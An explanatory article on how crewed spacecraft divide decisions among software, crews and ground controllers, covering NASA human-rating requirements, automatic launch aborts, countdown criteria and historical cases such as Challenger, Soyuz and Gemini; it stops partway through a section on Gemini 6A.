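# Which decisions on a crewed spacecraft should stay with humans: launch, landing and collision avoidance under automation

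## Who makes decisions on a crewed spacecraft now?

Onboard software, the crew and controllers on the ground share control of a crewed spacecraft. The software does most of the flying. Computers have steered nearly every crewed rocket to orbit since the first flights, and they now also dock capsules with the International Space Station and fly them home. People keep a smaller set of decisions, such as whether to launch, where to land and when to dodge debris. Engineers have argued since the 1960s about which decisions people should keep. Plans for missions to Mars have made the question more urgent, because controllers on Earth will be too far away to help in an emergency.

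### One mission, from countdown to splashdown

NASA's Crew-12 mission took four people to the station in February 2026 in a Dragon, a capsule SpaceX builds and launches on its own Falcon 9 rocket. In the countdown NASA (2026) published, SpaceX's launch director had to give a "go" twice, for loading propellant 45 minutes before liftoff and for launch inside the final minute. Between the two, SpaceX armed the escape system, which can pull the capsule away from a failing rocket. From that moment a Dragon crew can trigger an abort themselves, according to Everyday Astronaut's launch-day timeline. An abort ends the planned flight early to save the crew; during launch, it separates the capsule from the rocket. Computers run the last seconds. The flight computer starts its final checks with a minute to go, and an engine controller, also a computer, commands ignition about three seconds before liftoff.

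The launch director on the ground, rather than the crew, gives the "go" for launch, but weather criteria and risk calculations limit the room for judgment. Before the first crewed Dragon launch, Hans Koenigsmann of SpaceX explained how the company assessed weather along the flight path, where the capsule might have to splash down after an abort. Some conditions each had to be "green", and the team then used a common risk number for the whole corridor, according to Spaceflight Now's *SpaceX crew launch comes with new weather constraints for downrange aborts* (2020). One briefing on this subject had 65 slides and took an hour. The astronauts also get a weather briefing, which Spaceflight Now's *Crew-2 mission timeline* lists more than four hours before liftoff.

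No one flew Crew-12's nine-minute ascent by hand. Software shut down and dropped the first stage, lit the second stage and released Dragon into orbit. Mike Burghardt, who led a Boeing team developing crewed spacecraft, explained why in Smithsonian magazine's *The Astronaut Question*: with so much thrust, "any small little mistake would easily send you off course." The crew's job is to monitor the ascent and abort if necessary.

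Dragon then took about 34 hours to reach the station through a series of engine burns. Starlust's *NASA's SpaceX Crew-12 joins Expedition 74 aboard ISS after successful docking* lists them by name, from a "phase burn" to the "approach initiation burn". SpaceX designed Dragon to dock without a pilot, and NASA had the crews of both the capsule and the station monitor the approach. Carreau's *NASA Crew-12 Docks To Space Station, Reestablishing Seven-Member Crew* reports that the docking went as designed.

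People on the ground decide when and where a crew comes home. Crew-12 had to wait for its relief, Crew-13, which docked on October 1, 2026 and freed the earlier crew to leave after 235 days, according to CBS News' *SpaceX's Crew 13 docks with space station* (2026). NASA and SpaceX pick a main and an alternate splashdown site about two weeks before a return. NASA's published criteria for Dragon set further decision points before the crew boards, in free flight, and before the deorbit burn, the engine firing that drops the capsule out of orbit. Ground planners also determine how quickly a spacecraft reaches the station when they fix the launch time and the burns. Crew-13 got there in under eight hours, a record for an American spacecraft, according to Wall's *Record breaker! SpaceX Crew-13 astronauts dock at ISS* (2026).

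The first crewed Dragon return, in August 2020, shows the last steps in more detail. SpaceX watched the weather until two and a half hours before undocking. If conditions were marginal and outside the accepted limits, SpaceX and NASA would make a joint recommendation on whether to go ahead. They left the final decision until both astronauts were ready inside the capsule. Software then took over again and made four departure burns. The deorbit burn came the next afternoon, 52 minutes before splashdown, according to a NASA timeline that SciTechDaily reprinted.

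### Automated and autonomous

In public announcements, NASA says that Dragon docks "autonomously", but the word has a different meaning in its technical standard for human rating, the process of certifying that a space system is fit to carry people. The standard defines "automated" as controlled by a machine rather than a human, and "autonomous" as able to operate independently of any system on Earth, with no real-time support from mission control (NASA, 2023). Dragon's docking is automated, but it is autonomous only if the capsule and its crew could finish it without contact with Earth, whether a person or a computer is steering.

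Automation shifts work from people to machines, while autonomy shifts it from the ground to the spacecraft, where either the crew or the software may do it. A spacecraft can have either property without the other. A capsule that flies itself while controllers approve each step is automated but depends on Earth. A crew steering by hand behind the Moon, out of radio contact, is autonomous with very little automation. Story Musgrave, who flew on the shuttle six times, told Smithsonian magazine that "a manned spacecraft isn't autonomous", since astronauts take their orders from mission control and rely on its analysis when something breaks.

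### Decisions made before the flight

Automation removes people from decisions less than it seems to, because people write the software. Suppose an engineer programs a rocket's computer to shut down the engines if the pressure in a tank falls below some value. During flight, the computer compares the pressure with that value, but the engineer made the decision, perhaps a year earlier, with time to run simulations and argue about the threshold with colleagues.

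Flight rules do the same job for people. According to the station crew's code of conduct, in the *Space Flight* part of the Code of Federal Regulations, they "outline decisions planned in advance of the mission". They are meant to reduce discussion during the flight. In 1966, Gemini 8 involved both a decision made in flight and one made in advance, within minutes of each other. A fault sent the capsule into an accelerating spin while the crew was out of radio contact. Neil Armstrong and David Scott decided to stop it by hand, using the thrusters reserved for re-entry. They then had to go home, because the mission rules required any crew that had used those thrusters to abort.

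A flight rule still differs from a line of code because a person applies it and may notice when it does not fit. The 2020 splashdown limits allowed for this. If the weather was outside the limits, NASA and SpaceX would make a joint recommendation instead of cancelling automatically. Rules can also be general enough to cover unforeseen events. On the first shuttle mission to service the Hubble Space Telescope, the crew was letting the air out of the airlock when they saw the telescope's solar panels shaking. Crew member Ken Bowersox told Smithsonian magazine that the standard rule is to undo whatever you just did if something unexpected follows and you are not sure why. They closed the valve and the shaking stopped, because the escaping air had been pushing on the panels. "A computer wouldn't have known the array was moving at all," Bowersox said. That is one anecdote, and a computer with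 a camera on the panels might have detected the movement, but only if someone had thought to put a camera there.

### The commander and the flight director

US regulations contain two separate arrangements for command in space. One is the space station's code of conduct, under which the flight director on the ground "is responsible for directing the mission". The station commander is the highest authority among those on board but works under the flight director. To deal with contingencies, do urgent safety work or conduct critical flight operations, the commander may change the crew's daily routine without asking, but should otherwise carry out the mission as the flight director directs. The code leaves the authority of a visiting capsule's commander to the flight rules.

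Subpart 1214.7 of the Code of Federal Regulations gives a NASA Commander "absolute authority" to take any action, including physical force, that the commander judges necessary for the safety of everyone on board. In normal flight the commander still answers to the flight director, so the full authority applies only in emergencies. The subpart also excludes station missions and licensed commercial flights. It therefore did not cover Jessica Meir as commander of Crew-12, though it would cover the commander of a NASA-operated flight around the Moon.

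Both arrangements establish which person outranks which, but neither mentions software. NASA's engineering requirements determine what a crew must be able to control.

### Levels and stages of automation

Many arrangements lie between a pilot with a stick and a computer that nobody can overrule. The usual scale for describing them comes from underwater work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of undersea vehicles and distinguished ten levels. In condensed form:

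1. The person does everything, without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then always informs the person.
8. It acts, and informs the person if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the person only if its program calls for that.
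10. It acts and ignores the person.

The step from level 5 to level 6 is larger than it looks. If the person is asleep, confused or busy, the action still goes ahead at level 6, whereas nothing happens at level 5.

A single number cannot adequately describe the automation of a system that monitors everything but leaves every decision to people. In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) therefore split a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. They also warned that automation changes people's work as well as replacing some of it. An astronaut who no longer steers must monitor the automation instead, which requires different skills.

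Crew-12's docking shows how the scale applies to each stage. Sensors gathered the information, and software analysed it to work out where the capsule was relative to the station. On Boeing's capsule, according to Burghardt, cameras photograph the station and the computer compares the pictures with a stored three-dimensional model. On Crew-12, both the gathering and the analysis were highly automated, although two crews were also watching. People had chosen the day, the port and the approach path, and the software chose each thruster firing within that plan. The software also carried out the firings, but the crew could step in, which puts the action stage at about level 6 or 7.

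Shuttle astronauts, by contrast, flew the last half-mile to the station by hand, guided by sensors and computers. Gathering and analyzing information were already largely automated, but choosing an action was perhaps at level 4 and carrying it out was near level 1. Most of the change from the shuttle to Dragon came in these last two stages.

### Anderson's proposal

Scales of this kind describe a division of labour without recommending one. Anderson (2026) recommends one in *Integrating Artificial Intelligence in Human-Rated Spacecraft Systems for Long Duration Spaceflight Missions*, a doctoral dissertation at Colorado State University. For missions as distant as Mars, Anderson favours a good deal of onboard AI because a message and its reply can take up to 40 minutes. But Anderson argues that launch decisions, landing decisions and manoeuvres to avoid a collision need human oversight because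 of "nuanced ethical considerations, intuition, and unforeseen edge cases".

The ethical argument is that AI lacks moral reasoning, so a system dividing up scarce oxygen, food or water might put the mission's objectives above the health of one crew member. The rest of the argument is that a person may anticipate situations missing from the system's training. The main example is a debris manoeuvre that adds months to the journey. Anderson also wants the crew to have a manual override at all times, so that they can stop or replace what the automation has chosen, and worries that crews who rely too much on AI will lose the skills they would need if it failed. Astronauts and analog astronauts (people who live through simulated missions on Earth) mostly shared these preferences in Anderson's small survey.

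This rule is too coarse for designers. "Human oversight" could describe anything from level 1 to level 7. Anderson gives the decision to the crew in the debris example but does not say in general whether the overseer should be on board or on the ground. Today, people on the ground decide on launch and on the time of return. A launch also involves more than one decision. At Crew-12's liftoff, a person gave the "go" and a computer lit the engines, and it would be odd to object to the second step on ethical grounds. The reasons are sounder than the list of decisions attached to them, and it helps to turn those reasons into tests for individual decisions.

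### Four tests for a decision

The first consideration is how much time is available, because there may be too little for a person to decide. Managers have two weeks to pick a splashdown site. Armstrong and Scott had just enough time to act, with only seconds before they would have blacked out. Some failures during ascent allow even less time, so people can only decide in advance, by setting the conditions under which the computer will act.

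It also matters who has the information. A team on the ground has the weather data for an entire ocean crossing, the crew could see a shaking solar panel from the window, and the software receives continuous measurements of the distance to the docking port. Anderson's appeal to intuition is strongest where people can perceive something the sensors do not report, and weak where they see the same numbers as the computer.

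Decisions also differ in how easily they can be reversed. Controllers can call off a countdown and try again another day, but they can't undo a deorbit burn. NASA and SpaceX already place human checks just before the steps that are hardest to undo: fuelling with the crew aboard, ignition, undocking and the deorbit burn. Pausing for human approval does little harm at these points, although it can do great harm in a launch abort, which is just as irreversible but may have to begin at once.

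The remaining test is whether values are in dispute. Everyone agrees that a capsule should meet the docking port gently, so choosing the thruster firings is a technical problem. People can reasonably disagree about how much danger to accept to finish a mission, or how many extra months in space a small gain in safety is worth, and better sensors or faster computers will not resolve that. Sometimes a limit that looks purely technical depends on a value judgment of this kind. A launch director can use the risk number for a launch corridor to see how dangerous the weather is, but a person had to decide how much danger was acceptable.

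## What do the rules require the crew to be able to control?

NASA requires its crews to be able to steer by hand, override the software and start an abort. It also requires software that can start an abort without anyone's approval. These requirements are in the agency's technical standard for human rating, NASA-STD-8719.29, which covers every crewed spacecraft that NASA develops, operates or uses for its own missions. Most concern what a crew must be able to do rather than who should normally do it, so a capsule that flies itself all the way can comply, provided the crew can step in.

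The standard dates from December 2023, but NASA moved its requirements unchanged from an earlier directive, NPR 8705.2. NASA deferred many of its own experts' comments to a future revision, which should bring the text into line with its Moon and Mars plans and its partnerships with companies. In mid-2026 a standards catalogue still listed the 2023 edition as the latest. NPR 8705.2 still governs the certification process. It passed its expiry date in July 2025, but NASA kept it on its list of directives.

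### Monitoring, operating and overriding

Under clause 4.4.1, the crew must be able to monitor, operate and control the spacecraft wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophic event or an abort. A catastrophic event is one that kills or permanently disables someone on board, or destroys a major part of the spacecraft and could have that result. NASA's reason for the clause is that crews improve a system's performance in many situations.

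The crew does not need a control for everything. A person probably could not operate the separate valves that meter propellant into an engine, so NASA suggests a throttle that moves several valves at once. Designers may also consider reaction time when they decide what the crew should control.

Clause 4.4.3 applies the same conditions to people controlling the spacecraft remotely, usually from mission control, because the crew may be unavailable or in another vehicle. Clause 4.3.9 requires any function whose loss would be catastrophic to work without contact with Earth, so the crew must be able to survive without help from the ground.

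Clause 4.4.2 requires that the crew be able to override "higher level" automation, including an automated abort, unless switching to manual control would itself cause a catastrophe. NASA's separate standard for crew health and human factors also requires human-rated spacecraft to have a way to override and shut down automation.

The exception is hard to apply to aborts. Suppose the software is about to abort because a sensor indicates that an engine is failing, but the crew believes the sensor is faulty. Blocking the abort saves the mission if the crew is right, but may kill them if they are wrong. Designers cannot know in advance whether the crew will be right, so they cannot simply classify the override as safe or unsafe. NASA leaves the implementation to the program building the spacecraft and to its Technical Authorities, officials who oversee safety and engineering and are funded separately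 from the program.

### The minimum that counts as manual control

Clause 4.5.1 requires the crew to be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude (the direction it points). Normally, navigation software estimates where the spacecraft is, guidance works out the path it should follow, and the flight control system fires the engines and thrusters to follow that path. NASA considers a separate flight control system for the crew the most robust arrangement, because it would bypass failures in all three. At a minimum, the crew must be able to bypass guidance and command the flight control system directly, to fly any path that system can achieve.

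Letting the crew choose from a menu does not meet this minimum, because the standard rules out "limiting the crew to choices presented by the automated guidance function". For example, a lunar lander's computer might offer three landing sites when the pilot can see boulders at all of them. The pilot could fly to a fourth site under manual control, but with only the menu would have to pick one of the three or abort. If guidance has a bad map or a wrong position, the error may affect every option, so choosing among them gives little protection. The menu is level 3 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, and the crew needs to be able to get much closer to level 1.

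The minimum form of manual control sends the crew's commands through the ordinary flight control system, so it protects against bad guidance but not against a failure of that system. Crews also need displays, instruments, video or windows to steer safely, and the spacecraft must handle well enough for a person to fly it.

The crew needs only a few commands to control another spacecraft during an approach. When an uncrewed vehicle approaches a crewed one, clause 4.6.1 requires that the crew be able to command it, at a minimum, to stop, continue or break away. Those commands are enough to prevent a collision, but the crew needs more control than that to fly their own spacecraft home.

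The manual control requirement does not apply while the rocket climbs through the atmosphere, roughly the first 100,000 feet (30 kilometres), if an analysis of the structural and thermal margins supports the exception. The rocket must stay within tight limits there to avoid breaking up or overheating, and usually only the guidance system can supply those limits. A pilot could only follow the system's instructions, so NASA sees no gain in manual control. Once the rocket leaves the atmosphere, the crew should be able to take over, even if software normally flies the rest of the ascent. The requirement also does not apply when nobody can steer, such as when a capsule is hanging under parachutes.

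### Where the rules require automation

During launch, clause 4.7.1.3 of the standard requires the spacecraft to monitor its rocket and start an abort automatically when it detects an impending catastrophic failure. NASA requires this because there is little time between detection and disaster. It concedes that some failures will give no warning and that an abort system cannot save the crew in every case.

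Clause 4.7.1.4 requires that the crew and the ground each be able to start an abort, as the automated system can, because they will probably have more data than it does. Some rockets carry explosives so that officials can destroy them if they stray towards a populated area. For these rockets, another clause requires the destruct command to trigger an abort first and leave the capsule enough time to escape.

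The standard supports abort systems by citing three catastrophic failures of crewed launch vehicles, two Soyuz and one shuttle. Both Soyuz crews survived because they had an abort system. The shuttle Challenger, which broke up in 1986, had no way to pull its crew clear. A third Soyuz crew survived a booster failure in October 2018. These are few cases, but they fit the engineering argument.

These clauses make an abort easier to start than to stop. Software, the crew and ground controllers can all start one, but clause 4.4.2 gives only the crew an explicit right to override, and that right applies only to automation. The clause leaves open whether the crew may block an abort that a ground controller has commanded.

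### Hazardous software and the deep-space rules

Clause 4.3.5 requires a way to limit the damage when critical software behaves dangerously. Developers must try to prevent such behaviour, but NASA acknowledges that it is very difficult to prove that complex software is free of it. The clause does not require a person to provide the protection. The right method depends on the phase of flight and how quickly the fault would cause harm.

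NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (HEOMD-003 Revision B; Bayt, 2024), which covers missions beyond low Earth orbit, explains why backup computers may not be enough. Spacecraft often carry several computers that compare their outputs, so that the others can outvote one with a hardware fault. But if all of them run the same program, an unexpected condition such as a division by zero can stop them all at once. The crew might then have to restart them, which could take longer than the emergency allows.

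Bayt gives designers three options:

- **Tolerate the failure.** A separate means of doing the job, perhaps with different software, takes over. Bayt prefers this wherever it is possible.
- **Recover from it.** The crew or the system restores the software, if there is time before disaster.
- **Accept the risk.** The program justifies this formally when the alternatives are unreasonable or some phase of flight leaves too little time.

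A hand controller wired through the same flight computers could meet the minimum in clause 4.5.1 but would fail if those computers did.

Most of the control requirements in the deep-space document match those in the general standard almost word for word. The deep-space document applies to landers, habitats and other deep-space systems, but not to the Orion capsule or its Space Launch System rocket, which stay under the older directive. NASA published the first version in March 2021 and revised it that November and in May 2024. Requirements for Mars landers and transport are still to come.

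The differences mostly reflect distance from Earth. Bayt writes "autonomous-from-Earth" where the general standard has only "autonomous". The goal is to make critical functions fully independent of external control. An allowance applies to slow-developing hazards when the crew can go home in another spacecraft. The main text of the manual control requirement has no exception, although a note repeats the reasoning about early ascent.

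The rule for leaving the Moon is the clearest case of required automation outside an Earth launch. Once the ascent has begun, the spacecraft must be able to finish it without help from the crew or from Earth, because the crew may be unable to enter commands in time, the forces of the ascent may incapacitate them, and the radio link may fail. Bayt adds that the crew may still have the ability to override the manoeuvre and fly it manually.

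### Who should normally decide

A lunar lander could meet the manual control requirement if the pilot flies the last minute of every landing by hand, or if the computer makes every landing and the pilot uses the controls only when something looks wrong. Both designs comply because the crew can bypass guidance, so the requirement doesn't determine whether a person or a computer routinely chooses the touchdown point.

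Bayt comes closest to describing the crew's normal role when explaining the monitoring requirement. Information about the spacecraft helps the crew decide whether the system is performing adequately "or if intervention is necessary". This describes a supervisor, but it does not forbid the crew from flying the spacecraft routinely. Each program must explain how its design uses the crew's abilities to carry out the mission and prevent aborts and catastrophes. NASA reviews the explanation but does not prescribe how the design should use those abilities.

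NASA's rules go a long way towards the manual override that Anderson wants, but they do not reserve launch, landing and collision avoidance for human judgment, as Anderson's proposal would. A spacecraft that dodges debris automatically would comply as long as the crew could take control of its path. The rules also do not require a person to give the final "go" for launch. Those choices are made through mission planning, flight rules and the chain of command.

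### Waivers

A program that cannot meet a requirement, or has a good reason not to, can ask for a waiver, which is documented permission to depart from the requirement. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) treats such requests as an expected part of setting proper requirements, so a waiver is not evidence that someone has broken the rules.

The request must identify the requirement, justify departing from it and explain how this would change the risk to the crew and the mission. It must also describe other ways of managing the risk and include the findings of the program's safety authority. Where human safety is at stake, the people who will take the risk, or their official representatives, must formally agree to it, so astronauts have a say in whether to give up a control that the standard would otherwise guarantee them.

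NASA can waive its own requirements but not federal law. The head of its safety office decides on requests for relief from the main human-rating directive, after consulting the agency's leaders where appropriate. For deep-space systems, Bayt requires the endorsement of the official in charge of exploration. The agency's chief engineer, its chief medical officer, the head of its safety office and the director of the Johnson Space Center must also agree to any waiver of the control requirements.

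A waiver can make a required human control optional. Crew Dragon has such a waiver, and manual control of SpaceX's Starship lunar lander is in dispute. In such cases, people on the ground decide long before the flight how much say the crew will have during it.

### Private flights

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses private launches in the United States, has a narrower purpose. Its rules for people on board are in Part 460 of the federal regulations, published online as the eCFR's *Human Space Flight Requirements* (2006). The rule that created Part 460, the FAA's *Human Space Flight Requirements for Crew and Space Flight Participants*, was meant to provide acceptable safety for the general public and make those on board aware of the risks. Part 460 has no counterpart to NASA's requirement for manual control.

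The FAA regulates how operators prepare a crew and a vehicle. *Human Factors Considerations in Commercial Human Space Flight* (FAA, 2024) explains that operators must account for human factors that could affect a crew's safety-critical work. These include how functions are divided between people and equipment, but the FAA does not prescribe a division. Operators must also test the vehicle's hardware and software together in flight before carrying passengers, according to a section of the regulations reprinted by CustomsMobile (2006).

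The training rules also focus on protecting the public. Under the eCFR's *Training of government astronauts with a safety-critical role*, astronauts must learn to do their jobs "so that the vehicle will not harm the public". They must train for aborts and emergencies to the extent that their performance could affect public safety. The section adds a condition for any astronaut who can control the flight path in real time, but it does not require anyone on board to have that ability.

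SpaceX objected that these rules duplicated NASA's training for government astronauts. The FAA replied in *US Commercial Space Launch Competitiveness Act Incorporation* (2024) that NASA does not share the FAA's authority over public safety during launch and re-entry, and that astronauts may be able to affect that safety. A company can use its NASA contract to show that it meets Part 460. Both agencies' rules therefore protect NASA crews on a commercial capsule, while only the FAA's protect customers on a purely private flight.

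In the Commercial Space Launch Amendments Act of 2004, Congress limited the FAA's power to make rules protecting people on board. The FAA could ban a design or practice only after it had caused a serious or fatal injury on a licensed flight, or had contributed to an event with a high risk of one. Congress has since extended that restriction several times. *FAA Announces New Commercial Space Rules* (Ryan, 2026) describes the FAA's proposals of November 2026 as a step towards a wider licensing overhaul in 2027. The proposals concern re-entry risks and requirements for "flight abort", which in FAA usage means ending a vehicle's flight in a controlled way to protect the public, not an abort to save the crew.

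## Who should decide to launch, and to abort a launch?

Launching a crew involves three decisions. Managers decide days or weeks ahead whether to accept the risk of the flight, and people should keep that decision because it depends on how much danger a mission is worth. During the countdown, people and computers can each stop the launch, and they should share that decision. After liftoff, the crew, ground controllers or a computer may have to abort. Computers should start the aborts that leave only a moment to act, and the crew should decide the slower ones.

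### Accepting the risk

Artemis II, the first crewed flight to the Moon's vicinity in more than 50 years, launched from Florida on April 1, 2026. Three weeks earlier, NASA managers held a two-day flight readiness review to decide whether the rocket, the Orion capsule and the ground systems were ready for launch. The astronauts joined remotely, and their commander, Reid Wiseman, said the crew was ready, according to SpaceQ. *Artemis II Ready to Go on April 1, Weather Permitting* (2026) reports that NASA's mission management team met again two days before launch and confirmed the "go".

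The managers gave no public estimate of the chance of losing the crew. NASA shared such figures in the shuttle era, and before the uncrewed Artemis I flight in 2022 it put the chance of losing Orion at 1 in 125. John Honeycutt, who chaired the mission management team, said the figures involve guesswork and that the mission's rocket, the Space Launch System (SLS), had flown only once. He suggested only that the odds of the mission going wrong were between 1 in 50 and 1 in 2, according to Wattles's *Unanimous vote in risk assessment clears way for 4 astronauts to launch*.

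There is too little data to give software a reliable risk estimate to compare with a limit. But without even a rough published estimate, outsiders cannot check whether managers accepted more risk than they would have thought reasonable a year earlier. Orion's heat shield came back from Artemis I with cracks and divots. NASA flew a similar shield on Artemis II and changed the return path to protect it, a change some critics called inadequate. Honeycutt said the review set aside quiet time for anyone to raise a dissenting concern, and nobody did.

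Launch officials who hear no objections cannot safely assume that their engineers agree, as the loss of the space shuttle Challenger showed. On the evening of January 27, 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid rocket boosters, advised against launching the next morning. The forecast was unusually cold, and they feared that the rubber O-rings sealing the booster joints would stiffen and leak. They recommended waiting until the seals were at 53°F (12°C) or warmer. NASA's booster managers challenged the advice, and one of them, Lawrence Mulloy, objected to creating a new launch criterion on the eve of a flight. Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers. The officials who gave the final "go" never heard about the dispute. A joint leaked hot gas, and Challenger broke up 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven people on board.

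The Challenger engineers had the information but not the authority to stop the launch, and their objection did not reach the people who had that authority. Mistry (2026), in *Assumption Management in Complex Spaceflight*, groups Challenger with the Apollo 1 fire and the loss of the shuttle Columbia as failures of interpretation, escalation, governance and organisational learning. All three had warning signs, but earlier successes and program momentum distorted how people read them. Before Challenger, shuttle boosters had come back with scorched seals, and each safe return made the damage look more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later called this pattern the normalization of deviance.

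A computer would have stopped Challenger's countdown if someone had programmed a temperature limit for the joints. Nobody had, and the engineers failed to impose one the night before launch, so software would have repeated the mistake. The better remedies are to set limits long before there is schedule pressure, and to make sure that an engineer's objection reaches whoever gives the "go".

### Stopping a countdown

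Launch commit criteria are limits that a launch team agrees on in advance and must meet before launch. Some concern the weather, and others the rocket and its ground equipment. According to Local 10's *NASA Artemis II* (2026), the Artemis II team could not launch through precipitation. It could not start fuelling if the forecast chance of lightning within 5 nautical miles (9 km) was above 20%. If lightning occurred within 10 nautical miles of the flight path, the team had to wait 30 minutes, unless measurements of clouds and electric fields met further conditions.

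NASA's *Artemis II Launch Day Updates* (2026) show how much judgment these limits left to people. The launch director, Charlie Blackwell-Thompson, gave the "go" for fuelling at 7:33 a.m. Late in the afternoon, a battery in the launch abort system seemed too warm. Engineers concluded that the instrument was probably wrong and let the count continue. The Eastern Range, which protects the public during launches from Florida, also had trouble with the link used to destroy the rocket if it goes off course, which alone would have prevented a launch. IBTimes UK's *NASA Artemis II Delayed?* reports that a NASA commentator, Derrol Nail, said the range was "no-go" but that this was not stopping the countdown. Engineers devised a test of the equipment, and it passed with more than an hour to spare.

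The team then extended a planned hold at ten minutes to finish its work. At 6:22 p.m. Blackwell-Thompson polled the team, and every position answered "go". From there a computer on the ground, the ground launch sequencer, ran the count. It pressurised the tanks, switched the rocket to its own power and checked thousands of sensors. About 30 seconds before liftoff it handed over to a second automated sequencer, which started the engines. A problem could still stop the clock, but the team had fewer ways to recover as the count went on:

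| When the clock stops | What the team can do |
|---|---|
| At 6 minutes | Hold for as long as the day's launch window allows |
| Between 6 minutes and 1 minute 30 seconds | Hold for up to 3 minutes, or go back to 10 minutes |
| After 1 minute 30 seconds, before the handover | Go back to 10 minutes, if enough of the window remains |
| After the handover | Give up for the day |

In February, the sequencer had stopped a count by itself during a fuelling rehearsal with no crew aboard. Engineers had spent hours working on a hydrogen leak where the fuel line meets the rocket. The leak stayed between 12 and 14%, under NASA's limit of 16%, according to AmericaSpace's *What Happened at Artemis-2 Wet Dress Rehearsal, and What is Next* (2026). With about five minutes left, the leak rate spiked and the sequencer halted the count, NASA (2026) reported.

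People had chosen the limit that the sequencer enforced. *NASA has a new problem to fix* reports that NASA had raised it from 4%, a cautious limit kept from the shuttle. The leak would have exceeded the old limit all afternoon. People can also hide a problem from the computer. In a 2022 rehearsal for Artemis I, launch controllers masked leak data that would have triggered an automatic hold. NASA explained that they wanted to practise as much of the countdown as possible. That was defensible with an empty capsule, but with a crew aboard it would remove a protection when it was needed.

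It makes sense to let either people or a computer stop a countdown, and to require approval from both before launch, because a needless stop does little harm. Artemis II had six more launch dates in April, whereas a missed warning could have killed its four astronauts. After liftoff, a needless abort is dangerous too, because the crew has to ride an escape rocket and come down under parachutes.

### How automatic abort works

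An abort system can work without identifying what has broken. If a rocket is turning faster than a healthy rocket ever would, something has failed, and engineers can find out what after the crew is safe. Hanson, Hill and Beard used this approach in *Launch Vehicle Failure Dynamics and Abort Triggering Analysis* for Ares I, a crew rocket that NASA cancelled in 2010. Sensors measured where the rocket was pointing and how fast it was turning, and software compared the measurements with limits that varied with altitude. Setting a limit too low can let a gust of wind trigger an abort from a healthy rocket, but setting it too high may mean the crew leaves too late.

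To find the limits, the engineers simulated thousands of healthy flights with different winds, engines and seasons. They first assumed that the results followed a bell curve and set each limit so that a healthy flight would cross it once in a million times. They then ran 2,000 new simulations, changing only the random numbers, and still got false aborts because extreme values were much more common than in a bell curve.

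So they fitted a different curve to the most extreme 5% of the results alone. In the simplified form they adopted, the limit is

x* = μ + σ ln(1/p*)

where μ is the value at which the extreme 5% begins, σ describes how slowly still larger values become rarer, and p* is the acceptable chance of a false alarm. A rocket has many chances to cross a limit on the way up. If readings 2,000 feet apart are nearly unrelated, a climb of 200,000 feet contains about 100 separate chances. To keep the total at one in a million, each must have a p* of one in 100 million, which moves the limit from 13.8σ to 18.4σ above μ.

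The engineers then used their judgment to add margins, including an allowance for severe gusts. They warned that the limits could cause false aborts in flight if the simulations misrepresented the rocket, and they recommended test flights before anyone relied on the limits.

Sensors fail too. *Abort Trigger False Positive and False Negative Analysis Methodology*, by Melcher, Cruz and colleagues, describes a low-pressure alarm with four sensors and three flight computers, each of which averages the four readings. If one sensor fails and reads zero, the average drops by about a quarter, which may look like a leak. If one sticks at the top of its scale, it can hide a real leak. Software therefore discards suspicious readings first, and the pressure must stay below the limit for a set time before a computer recommends an abort. SLS generally requires two measurements to agree, according to *Application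 of Fault Management Theory to the Quantitative Selection*, a paper by Lo, Breckenridge and Johnson on the rocket's abort triggers. Flight computers can also vote on the result.

All this checking takes time, and the escape motor needs a little more to reach full thrust. Hanson and colleagues assumed that a computer would make the abort decision whenever a rocket lost control, because aerodynamic forces can tear the rocket apart very quickly. Waiting for a person to read a display and move a handle could use up all the time the crew had.

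### Fast failures and slow ones

Other failures leave the crew time to think. Lo and colleagues describe how SLS sends Orion a different message for each kind of failure. If the danger is immediate, the rocket sends an "abort recommendation", and Orion's software starts the abort at once. If the rocket is stable but will not reach orbit, it sends a warning, and the crew chooses the best moment to leave. Losing two of the four main engines requires an immediate abort. Losing one early in the flight produces a warning, but losing one later may not require an abort, because the other three can still get the rocket to orbit. The flight director can also order the crew to abort.

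NASA had divided the work in much the same way for Apollo. Early in a Saturn V's ascent, the emergency detection system would abort automatically if the rocket broke apart, turned too fast or lost two or more first-stage engines. The crew switched the automatic mode off about two minutes after liftoff, by which time the air was thin and failures would develop more slowly. For other problems, such as a guidance failure or a change in tank pressure, the system only turned on a light or moved a gauge. The commander then decided whether to twist the abort handle, and was generally supposed to wait for two separate signs of trouble. No Apollo crew had to use the system.

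Two Soyuz crews had to escape from failing rockets, one helped by a computer and the other by people on the ground. On October 11, 2018, about two minutes into the flight of Soyuz MS-10, one of the four side boosters failed to separate cleanly and hit the rocket's core. The automatic system pulled the capsule away, and Aleksey Ovchinin and Nick Hague landed safely in Kazakhstan. Investigators traced the failure to a sensor that workers had damaged during assembly.

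On September 26, 1983, a fire broke out under a Soyuz on the pad shortly before liftoff. It burned through cables, so the escape system did not fire automatically, and the crew, Vladimir Titov and Gennady Strekalov, had no way to fire it themselves. Two controllers in separate rooms each had to send a command by radio. They did so seconds before the rocket exploded, and both cosmonauts survived. Requiring two people guarded against an accidental firing, but it delayed the crew's escape.

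Both methods worked, so the two cases don't prove that computers are better. The 1983 fire shows why NASA's rules now let the software, the crew and the ground each start an abort, because one failure can disable any one of them. At the Artemis launch pad, only the launch director and the assistant launch director can flip the ground's abort switch, according to NASA's *Artemis Teams Successfully Test Uninterruptible Power for Mobile Launcher*.

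### When people were right to overrule the instruments

On December 12, 1965, the engines of Gemini 6A's rocket lit and then shut down after little more than a second, because an electrical plug had dropped out of the rocket's tail too early. Its release also started the mission clock in the cabin, which normally meant the rocket had left the ground. A rocket that rises even slightly and loses thrust will fall back and explode, so the rules called for the crew to eject. Wally Schirra and Tom Stafford had felt no movement and stayed in their seats. They reached orbit in the same capsule three days later.

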